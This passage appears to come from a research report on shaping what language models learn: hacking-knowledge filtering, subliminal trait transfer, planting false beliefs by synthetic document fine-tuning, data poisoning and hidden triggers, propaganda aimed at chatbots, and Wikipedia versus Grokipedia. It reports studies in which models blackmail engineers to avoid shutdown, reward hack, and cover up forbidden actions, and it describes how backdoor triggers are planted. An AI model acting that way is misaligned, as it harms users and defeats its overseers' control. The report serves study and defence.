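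O'Brien (2026), the study's lead author, has since written on the forum LessWrong that the study painted a "too rosy" picture of filtering. In 2025, an attacker who could supply the missing information seemed to have little need for the model. By autumn 2026, models could do long pieces of work on their own, so such an attacker may gain a great deal from using one. O'Brien still thinks filtering prevents learning but considers it insufficient for open-weight models.

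Replies to the posts also object that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics. Preventing that would require removing the general knowledge too. This seems more of a problem for skills than for details that don't follow from principles, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment.

The largest public attempt to filter hacking skill out of a model's training had a modest effect. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found hacking material in both its training text and its reinforcement learning tasks, and removed it. The company had reason to do this, because a government evaluation published by NIST, the US standards institute, found that the safeguards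 on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

The new model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version, so it failed twice as often. It still did better than Kimi K3, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

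The removal probably did so little for two reasons. Moonshot kept general programming skills, and much of hacking is reading code and noticing mistakes in it. The removal also came late. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training was presumably still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the text from the start.

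One company's restraint also has a limited effect while others don't do the same. The same report lists a DeepSeek model as scoring 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than the filtered Kimi. The Indian Express quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than keeping hacking skills out of reach.

### Traits that don't show in the text

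All these filters examine the text, but a model can pass on some traits through text that contains no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

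The original explanation requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. Suppose a small change *d* in the weights turns the starting model into the cat-loving teacher. For a given list of numbers, let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this movement and *d* is proportional to

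*d* · (*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = ‖*Jd*‖²

which is never negative. Learning to copy the numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst sideways, even though numbers have nothing to do with cats. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the argument no longer applies. Even with the same weights, it doesn't guarantee that the student's favourite animal will change.

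Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends heavily on the prompt and on the settings for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. With a medium-sized add-on, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. The share fell to 19.9% when the system prompt used in testing differed from the one used in training. The effect was weaker with a very small or very large add-on, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

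*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect when all the weights were trained, though in a much smaller model. The student and teacher needn't share starting weights, training text, size or design, but the effect is much stronger when they do. When both came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, 19% did, with a median rise of only 0.8 points.

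*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals and found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. These models are much larger than most of those in Tang and colleagues' experiments, and the tests may have been too small to detect a rise of about a point. A developer who wants to avoid the problem should probably generate training text with a model from another family, but developers often use an earlier version of the same model, which carries the greatest risk.

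The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model was trained to count letters in words, reaching 97.6% accuracy, and then answered ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. A student from the same base model improved at letter counting after training on those answers, though it remained far below the teacher. A student from a different base model didn't improve.

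A trait can even pass from one model to another through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write lists of numbers or made-up syllables, and trained it on scores from a judge model that had a favourite animal. The student never saw any text from the judge, but in 17 of 48 set-ups its preferences shifted towards the judge's. The shifts were small, with the relative likelihood of two animals changing by about 7% in one example. The score was the probability that the judge assigned to each list, rather than the kind of grade developers usually ask for. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

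These experiments involve preferences, habits and skills, and none tests whether a false date such as 1931 can spread in this way. A developer worried about hidden traits could look for them in the model instead of the text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the change in a student model's weights to identify what the student has learned, without seeing the training data.

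## Can someone plant a chosen belief in a model?

In the subliminal-learning experiments, a trait spread through text that never mentioned it. A more direct way to get a model to repeat a particular claim is to write the text it trains on. Developers can do this cheaply, and it works well when the claim is plausible. Outsiders first have to get their text past the developer's filters, and most of the evidence that they influence chatbots concerns web search, not training.

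### Documents that take a claim for granted

The main technique is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). One model writes thousands of varied documents that treat a claim as settled, and a second model trains on them. To teach a model that the footbridge opened in 1931, a researcher would first write a few paragraphs describing a world in which it did. One model would turn this description into news articles, textbook passages, council reports and so on, then revise each one. The second model would then train on these documents just as models train on web pages in pre-training.

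Anthropic researchers reported in April 2025 that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) could insert all but the most implausible beliefs they tried. "Belief" here means only that a model consistently behaves as if a claim were true. The researchers had safety uses in mind, such as overwriting dangerous knowledge, or making a model falsely believe it has an opportunity to misbehave and seeing whether it takes it.

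In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly models hold such beliefs. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model. For each fact they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, which cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, which helped keep the model from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated answers.

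The variety of the documents mattered. When the researchers replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but was much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. A model can probably predict paraphrases by learning the wording they share, whereas varied documents have little in common except the claim.

Consistency between the documents also mattered more than how realistic they looked. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that inconsistency weakened their false biology texts.

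### Which false facts lasted

Slocum and colleagues chose facts at four levels of plausibility.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did it survive challenges? | Could a specially trained probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
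| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Less often | Yes |

The researchers asked models about each planted fact directly and also gave them tasks that depended on it. One model had learned that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. It had to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. Models consistently acted on the planted facts in practical tasks, except when the facts were blatantly false.

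In harder tests, the researchers told the trained models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that stated the planted fact. When a Claude model argued against the fact for four turns, the trained models often argued back, citing details from their training documents.

Two other methods did worse. A fact supplied only in the prompt influenced the model's work, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly, performed poorly throughout.

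Longer reasoning didn't help the models find the errors either. The researchers planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, told it to look for contradictions, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. None of the four ways of extending the reasoning consistently weakened the beliefs. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F.

Training on blatant errors gave less consistent results. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticize a text stating it.

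The last column of the table comes from probes, small classifiers that label a statement true or false using the numbers a model computes while processing it. Ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, classified most planted facts as true and the original facts as false. They did the same for facts supplied in a prompt, even though models often abandoned those facts when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

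For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes missed the most plausible falsehoods. Where they succeeded, they may have detected something other than falsehood, since the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

False answers tended to be easier to plant if the model already gave them a higher probability before training, and that probability predicted much of the difference in success between facts (*r*² was near 0.6 on most tests). The footbridge's date would therefore probably be easy to change, because a model that has seen it only once or twice is unlikely to rate 1934 as much more probable than 1931.

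### How firm is a planted belief?

The scores could make the beliefs look firmer than they are. A Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. If 40 answers out of 100 gave the false fact, 10 gave the true one and 50 were unclear, the model would score 80%. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Anthropic's earlier results, treats measurement as the core problem. It argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than definite beliefs that someone can look up. The model that both used and rejected the false law of gravity is a good example.

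Planting a fact can also disturb unrelated beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training changed related beliefs as expected in a model with 3 billion weights, but it also changed others that should have stayed the same. In a model with 8 billion weights, training left unrelated beliefs mostly intact but didn't always change the related ones.

A developer might prefer a false fact that can be switched on and off. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by pairing each training document with a prompt containing the document's fact. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting an ordinary model. But they held up less well against pushback in longer conversations than beliefs from standard SDF, which used 10,000 documents per fact.

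### Teaching values the same way

Developers also use SDF to teach models how to behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to stop Claude from misbehaving in invented dilemmas. In one, a model finds out that engineers plan to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail one of them.

The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and included hardly any cases in which the model acts on its own. When it acted on its own, it seemed to fall back on what pre-training had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 did behave worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

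The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant resists the temptation. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over three tests.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
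| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the model's misconduct rate on the test, but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the developer loses a warning sign while the problem remains. The advice examples resemble the test much less, because the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, but the model trained on them did best in the audits.

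The SDF documents included stories about AIs that behave admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later RL.

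The models still used blackmail in almost one case in five, in tests that Anthropic designed for its own models. They also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they may have learned part of the constitution as facts about a character without applying it to themselves.

Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught the constitution better than chats did, and they cite Slocum and colleagues for the same finding. But Slocum and colleagues found that documents worked better only when training skipped the user's side of the chat. When the model trained on both sides, chats worked just as well.

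Training on documents can even determine what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on documents about different written specifications of their intended behaviour, then given identical fine-tuning. The models adopted different values depending on the specification. An auditor couldn't have predicted the difference from the fine-tuning examples alone.

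Teaching models values that carry over to new situations remains hard. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Since then, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

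Political opinions seem to follow a similar pattern. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect was smaller for questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected results on a task that measures gender bias.

### Does text about misbehaving AI cause misbehaviour?

If stories about well-behaved AIs improve a model, text about badly behaved ones might make it worse. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack (exploit flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task) but gave no examples of it. This training could increase or decrease reward hacking.

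The researchers describe these results as preliminary. Documents written for an experiment also repeat the same point far more often than an ordinary web crawl does. The results therefore show that such text can influence a model, but not how much of a commercial model's misconduct comes from science fiction or news about AI.

### A trigger is easier to plant than a fact

Outsiders can't choose a developer's training text, but they can publish pages that crawlers may collect. Data poisoning means planting text to change what a model learns. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to install a hidden trigger in models of several sizes, so that a particular phrase in the prompt made them write nonsense.

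According to *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, 250 documents were enough to get information into a model, regardless of the model's size or the amount of clean text around them. That description makes it sound as if 250 pages could change what a chatbot says about a war, which the study didn't show.

A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts the planted documents, and adding more clean text doesn't change that. But many pages support a well-known fact. Earlier research cited by Slocum and colleagues suggests that when documents conflict, what a model learns depends partly on how often each version appears. If a million pages give the true version, 250 false ones make up 0.025% of the total. If only five pages give 1934 for the footbridge, 250 pages that give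 1931 would make up 98%. An obscure fact might therefore be nearly as easy to plant as a trigger, as long as filtering and deduplication don't remove the planted pages.

A trigger also only has to produce one kind of response to one phrase, whereas a belief has to show up in answers to many different questions. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, false facts typically took hold after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. That range isn't directly comparable with the trigger study's 250 documents, because Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, while the trigger study added its documents during pre-training.

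### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planting claims in chatbots is Pravda, a network of automated websites that spreads Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. According to Centrum.cz, it published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, most of which nobody reads. The articles seem meant for crawlers and search engines.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories as fact in 33% of cases, according to La Nación's *Advierten por posibles infiltraciones de propagandas rusas en inteligencias artificiales*. In a January 2026 test, some chatbots seemed to have improved, but others still spread false stories.

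A test by the German public broadcaster NDR suggests a smaller influence. Chatbots cited the network in 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz. With so few queries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. Unlike NewsGuard's test, NDR's counted citations, and a chatbot can repeat a story without citing the network. NDR's figures also suggest that the German site is publishing less. It published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but averaged 100 a day in June 2026.

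None of these percentages shows that the network's claims have entered a model's weights. Seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 test cited specific Pravda articles, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, so they probably retrieved the articles while answering. Retrieval is also the more likely explanation for false stories about recent events, because a model can't have learned a story that appeared after its training data ended. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, says Russian propaganda exploits "data voids", searches that return few results.

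A study by the think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), also points to retrieval. Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims from another Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them. Demos highlights false material that chatbots find on credible-looking sites when they search the web.

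Some of Pravda's pages may well have been used in training too. Developers can block the network's addresses, and deduplication should remove many reposted articles, though translations are more likely to get through. If a page gets through, the model may not discount it for coming from a poor source. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, it made little difference whether the documents quoted real institutions, invented ones or none.

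To test whether the network's pages affected a model's training, researchers could turn off web search and ask the model about false stories that only the network had published before the model's training cutoff. A model trained without those pages would be a good control, but only a developer could easily provide one.

There is stronger evidence that people have tried to plant beliefs in models than that they have succeeded. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One plan called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly edits meant to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. Another proposed a site in Armenia that imitated Wikipedia. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting provider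 later blocked.

### What developers and outsiders can each do

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers through its training or through the pages it finds while answering, and they face different obstacles in each case.

| | Developer | Outsider, through training | Outsider, through web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Chooses the text and can keep training until the claim holds | Must get pages past crawlers, filters and deduplication | Needs a page that the search returns |
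| Scale | 10,000 to 40,000 documents per fact, for $80 or less | About 250 documents for a trigger, probably far more for a well-known fact | One page may be enough if few others cover the topic |
| Visibility | Hard to detect without access to the weights or training text | The pages are public, but few people can tell which models trained on them | Often visible, because chatbots can cite the page |
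| Reversal | The developer can return to an earlier copy of the model | The developer has to find the pages and retrain | The developer can block the site, or its host can take it down |

A developer may also announce such a change, as xAI did with its plan to rewrite the training data for its chatbot Grok.

Open-weight models let outsiders do much of what a developer can. Slocum and colleagues didn't develop Llama, but they downloaded it, planted a false fact and tested the result. Anyone with enough computing power could do the same and publish the altered model under a new name. Because the researchers used LoRA, their changes were in a small add-on that could be removed to restore the original. Someone who downloaded a version with the add-on already merged into the weights would have to find the original model to undo the changes, and might have no reason to look for it.

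## What do Wikipedia and Grokipedia show about control of reference works?

A claim planted on a new website has to get past a developer's filters, but text from an encyclopedia that developers already trust usually gets through. Developers train models on Wikipedia, chatbots look things up in it, and some people use chatbots to write for it. The people who decide what an encyclopedia accepts therefore influence what models repeat. English Wikipedia's volunteer editors have voted to keep AI-written text out, while Elon Musk's company xAI uses its language model, Grok, to write its own encyclopedia, Grokipedia.

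Wikipedia's share of a model's training text is hard to know. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) repeats a 2023 estimate of 3% to 5% for ChatGPT. The share is probably smaller now, because developers train on trillions of words and English Wikipedia has only about 5 billion. But developers also use Wikipedia to choose other material. The SYNTH dataset, for example, is built around Wikipedia's list of vital articles. Citations in AI answers are easier to count, and DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, put the number for Wikipedia at roughly 25 million.

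### Circular citation

Errors moved between Wikipedia and the press long before chatbots existed, through a process called circular citation, or "citogenesis". Somebody adds an unsourced statement to an article, and a journalist copies it without mentioning Wikipedia. Later, an editor looks for a source, finds the newspaper story and adds it as a footnote. The statement now looks well supported, though nobody has checked it.

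In 2008, an American student jokingly added "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, as another name for the animal. British newspapers repeated the name, and the article later cited one of them as evidence for it.

Agreement among sources is good evidence only if they got their information separately. If three newspapers each have a 10% chance of getting a date wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is 10%, but the reader sees three footnotes either way.

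Chatbots make the loop easier to start and harder to trace. In the footbridge example, a travel writer got the year 1931 from a chatbot. A Wikipedia editor could add that year to an article and cite the travel site, and a developer could then train a model on the article. A chatbot built on that model might cite Wikipedia for a date that an earlier chatbot had supplied. The Australian technology magazine Information Age, in a report on Wikipedia's AI rules, quotes a warning about such a "feedback loop of AI making something up".

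Wikipedia's edit history helps people find these loops. Each change has a date, so an editor can see whether a claim was in the article before a newspaper printed it. But the editor also needs a dated copy of the newspaper page. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles preserved by the Internet Archive, according to a figure quoted in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), published in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost. The Signpost also reports that The New York Times and The Guardian have limited or blocked the Archive's access, largely because they fear AI companies will use the Archive to collect their articles.

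### English Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI-generated text in steps. In August 2025, they allowed quick deletion of suspected AI-generated articles. In November, they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles "from scratch", which Willison (2025) reproduces. The guideline didn't cover additions to existing articles. A broader one replaced it on 20 March 2026.

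Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest changes to their own writing, as long as a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other languages' Wikipedias, subject to separate guidance. The guideline's first version allowed "refinements" to an editor's writing, but a week later it allowed "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

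404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* gives the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports give it as 44 to 2. The difference hardly matters, because Wikipedia settles such discussions by judging whether there is consensus, and both counts show overwhelming support. The low turnout matters more, because fewer than 50 people set a rule for an encyclopedia that almost a million people edit each year. Others could have joined the discussion, but only if they knew about it.

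One of the editors' two main reasons was that AI text often breaks Wikipedia's content policies, especially the requirement that a published source support each statement. Even when asked only to improve the wording, a model can change a sentence's meaning so that the source no longer supports it.

The other reason is that a person can generate an article in a minute, but a volunteer may need an hour to check its footnotes. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal agreement that editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told 404 Media that reports of AI-related problems were overwhelming editors. AI agents could make this much worse. Lebleu pointed out to the journalist Bill Adair that an agent can keep going 24 hours a day. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against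 AI-generated content* (2026) describes a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist that wrote several articles and edited others in early March.

### Enforcing it

Volunteers do much of the enforcement. WikiProject AI Cleanup looks for AI text and maintains a list of signs of it, such as invented references and promotional wording. Since December 2025, a software filter has also flagged edits that may contain AI text, and since September 2026 another has flagged citations that may have come from a chatbot. Later that month, Wikipedia's editing software began to warn people who paste text that still contains a chatbot's hidden formatting data. People should be able to avoid that warning by retyping the text or cleaning it up in another program first.

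Under the guideline, editors also can't sanction someone just for sounding like a chatbot, because some people naturally write that way. It recommends checking whether the text complies with the content policies. This protects innocent editors, but a volunteer still has to open the sources to check the text.

Wikipedia already contained some AI text when the rule passed. Researchers at Princeton University found in 2024 that AI had probably created about 5% of 3,000 new English articles from that August. The figure covers only new articles and depends on AI detectors. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, reports in its post *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that it saw more and more text with signs of AI use during the first half of 2025. Not all of it was a problem, but the organisation warns that the cited sources often don't support such text. This is harder to catch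 than an invented reference because the footnote leads to a real page, which somebody has to read.

The translation exception leaves another gap, because English Wikipedia's editors can't set the rules for the more than 300 other language editions. German Wikipedia already had a similar policy, but an AI-written article from an edition without one could enter English Wikipedia as a permitted translation. The translating model can also add its own mistakes, as 404 Media had previously reported.

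The rule also concerns how a sentence was written, not whether it is true. It doesn't apply if an editor personally types that the footbridge opened in 1931 and cites the travel site, because no model wrote the sentence for Wikipedia. Another editor could reject the travel site as unreliable, but only after someone notices the sentence. Earlier research on Wikipedia found that articles tend to show less bias when editors revise them more often, but an article about a small town's footbridge may go years without a substantial edit.

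Phoning the archive wouldn't be enough either, because Wikipedia bars original research. An editor can't cite a phone call, even one that establishes the correct year, so the archive would have to publish its record first. The rule makes sense for an encyclopedia whose editors are mostly anonymous, since readers can't check a private call. It also means that Wikipedia can repeat a published error until the correct information is published.

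### Musk's plan to rewrite the training data

In June 2025, Musk announced on X that xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage.

The complaint has some merit, because pre-training also reinforces errors and no group of volunteers could check all the training text. A model can compare thousands of documents and find contradictions that a human editor would miss. With access to good sources, it could correct many mistakes.

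Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984* and accused Musk of wanting to rewrite history because Grok's answers didn't match his views. Whatever Musk's motives, the plan would have a technical weakness, because finding a contradiction doesn't reveal which side is right. If three travel sites give 1931 for the footbridge and the archive's page gives 1934, a model that follows the majority would wrongly change the archive's date to 1931. Retraining on the rewritten text would then remove the disagreement that could have exposed the mistake. If the same model keeps judging and rewriting, its successors are likely to move towards the claims it favours, as with any biased verifier.

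"Adding missing information" carries a similar risk. A model that searches for the information can cite a source. If it instead fills the gap from its weights, the addition is an unfounded output, and the next model learns it as part of a corrected corpus.

### An encyclopedia edited by Grok

Grokipedia resembles the first half of that plan. Musk announced it in September 2025 in reply to David Sacks, an investor and ally of Donald Trump, according to Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025). Sacks had called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" and complained that left-wing activists fought reasonable corrections to its biographies, which he considered worse because developers trust Wikipedia as training data. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, expected little from Grokipedia, telling The Washington Post that language models weren't good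 enough to write encyclopedia articles and would make many errors.

Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. According to Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, Musk said on a podcast that Grok had gone through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and changed or extended them with information from the web. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that the Grokipedia articles carrying Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence were on average 90% similar to the originals, and the others were 77% similar. Much of Grokipedia at launch was therefore the work of Wikipedia's editors.

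Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a correction, which Grok accepts or rejects. By early 2026, Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself, according to an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center in *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

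Some of its decisions look sensible. It proposed adding a dispute between the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a television host to her entry, then rejected it as a minor personal conflict. Others are worrying. On 31 January, it suggested adding to Musk's entry that the Jeffrey Epstein files had never mentioned him, although files released the day before had mentioned him several times. A reviewer that shares the author's sources and blind spots may well approve this kind of error.

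For a few months, Grok decided on suggested edits quickly, with a median wait of about three minutes. After noticing that some suggestions had waited more than six weeks, DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April 2026. To test whether the delays affected only sensitive topics, they submitted the uncontroversial fact that SpaceX, another Musk company, had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion got no decision either, nor did other users' submissions of the same news. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting.

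Spam doesn't explain the stall, since 97% of the submissions were labelled as factual updates and Grok had previously accepted about three-quarters of such updates. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the article text. xAI had given no public explanation. Updates resumed in late September, according to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), an assessment for Nieman Lab, which covers journalism.

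### Who can correct what?

| | English Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can correct an entry | Almost anyone, though other editors can undo the change | Grok, which also decides on readers' suggestions |
| What counts as a source | Published sources that editors consider reliable | Whatever Grok accepts, including many sources that Wikipedia's editors reject |
| Whether changes are visible | Each change has a date and an account, and editors argue in public | Articles have a log of suggestions and decisions, but the log has changed retroactively |

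The log became unreliable after what seems to have been a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026. Suggestions are tied to highlighted passages, and when the rewrite altered those passages, the software relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. In the entry for the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. Someone auditing Grok's decisions from the current log would get the wrong acceptance rate. DiResta and Robertson noticed the change only because the Tow Center had saved an earlier copy.

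Wikipedia is open, but some people still find it hard to get an article corrected. Adair considers the article about him accurate, but thinks it dwells on trivial events, neglects important ones and lacks criticism of his work. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy keeps him from editing it. He can ask someone else to, but a newcomer may not know how, and an experienced editor can cite a dozen policies in reply.

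Grokipedia's supporters see an advantage here. International Business Times UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?* reports that Nuseir Yassin, a video creator known as Nas Daily, judged Grokipedia's 10,000-word article about him 95% accurate, but it said that he had divorced, and he had never married. Yassin welcomed being able to contest this without "begging an anonymous editor". For someone with a false claim in their biography, a decision in three minutes is an improvement. During the stall, though, nobody was making decisions, and there was no other editor to ask.

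People can also organise to influence Wikipedia. Bluerasberry and colleagues mention a complaint by HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media group, about a project that trains activists to edit articles on human rights and the war in Gaza. They also discuss a New York Times report that people working for Epstein used networks of fake accounts to soften his biography. Public edit histories make such campaigns easier to discover, provided someone checks them.

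### Measuring errors and bias

Adair's own biography makes a good test, because he knows the answers. Grokipedia has two articles under his name, both labeled "fact-checked by Grok". One confuses him with a baseball player who died in 2002. In the other, he found 32 errors in 5,600 words, or about one every 175 words. He thought Grok had made up seven of them. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors. At Grokipedia's rate, it would have had about four.

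Two articles are too few to establish an error rate for six million. Adair also thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia, which finds details in obscure parts of the web and sometimes adds context that Wikipedia lacks. In the footbridge example, that would help if Grok found the archive's page and do harm if it found the travel site's.

Critics often point to Grokipedia's sources as evidence of poor quality. DiResta reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Mantzarlis found 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors call "generally unreliable", compared with 53% on Wikipedia. But Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources per article. Doubling Wikipedia's citations, with the same rate of unreliable sources, would raise its share to about 78% (1 − 0.47²), so the extra citations could explain most of the gap.

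Grokipedia's larger number of citations can't explain how often it cites sources that Wikipedia has blacklisted. Nearly 22% of its controversial articles cite one, against 2% of Wikipedia's, and doubling Wikipedia's citations would raise that share only to about 4%. Triedman and Mantzarlis also counted 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website, on Grokipedia and none on Wikipedia. These measures use Wikipedia's own judgements of reliability, which are part of what Musk disputes, but that objection is weak for a site like Stormfront.

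Political bias is harder to measure. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A classifier estimated how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. An article's "lean" is the average difference between the two estimates. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. For Democrats, the average difference in lean between the two encyclopedias was almost zero.

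The researchers then used a score based on votes in Congress that runs from about −1 for the most liberal politicians to 1 for the most conservative. On average, the difference between the two encyclopedias was

0.067 + 0.227 × score

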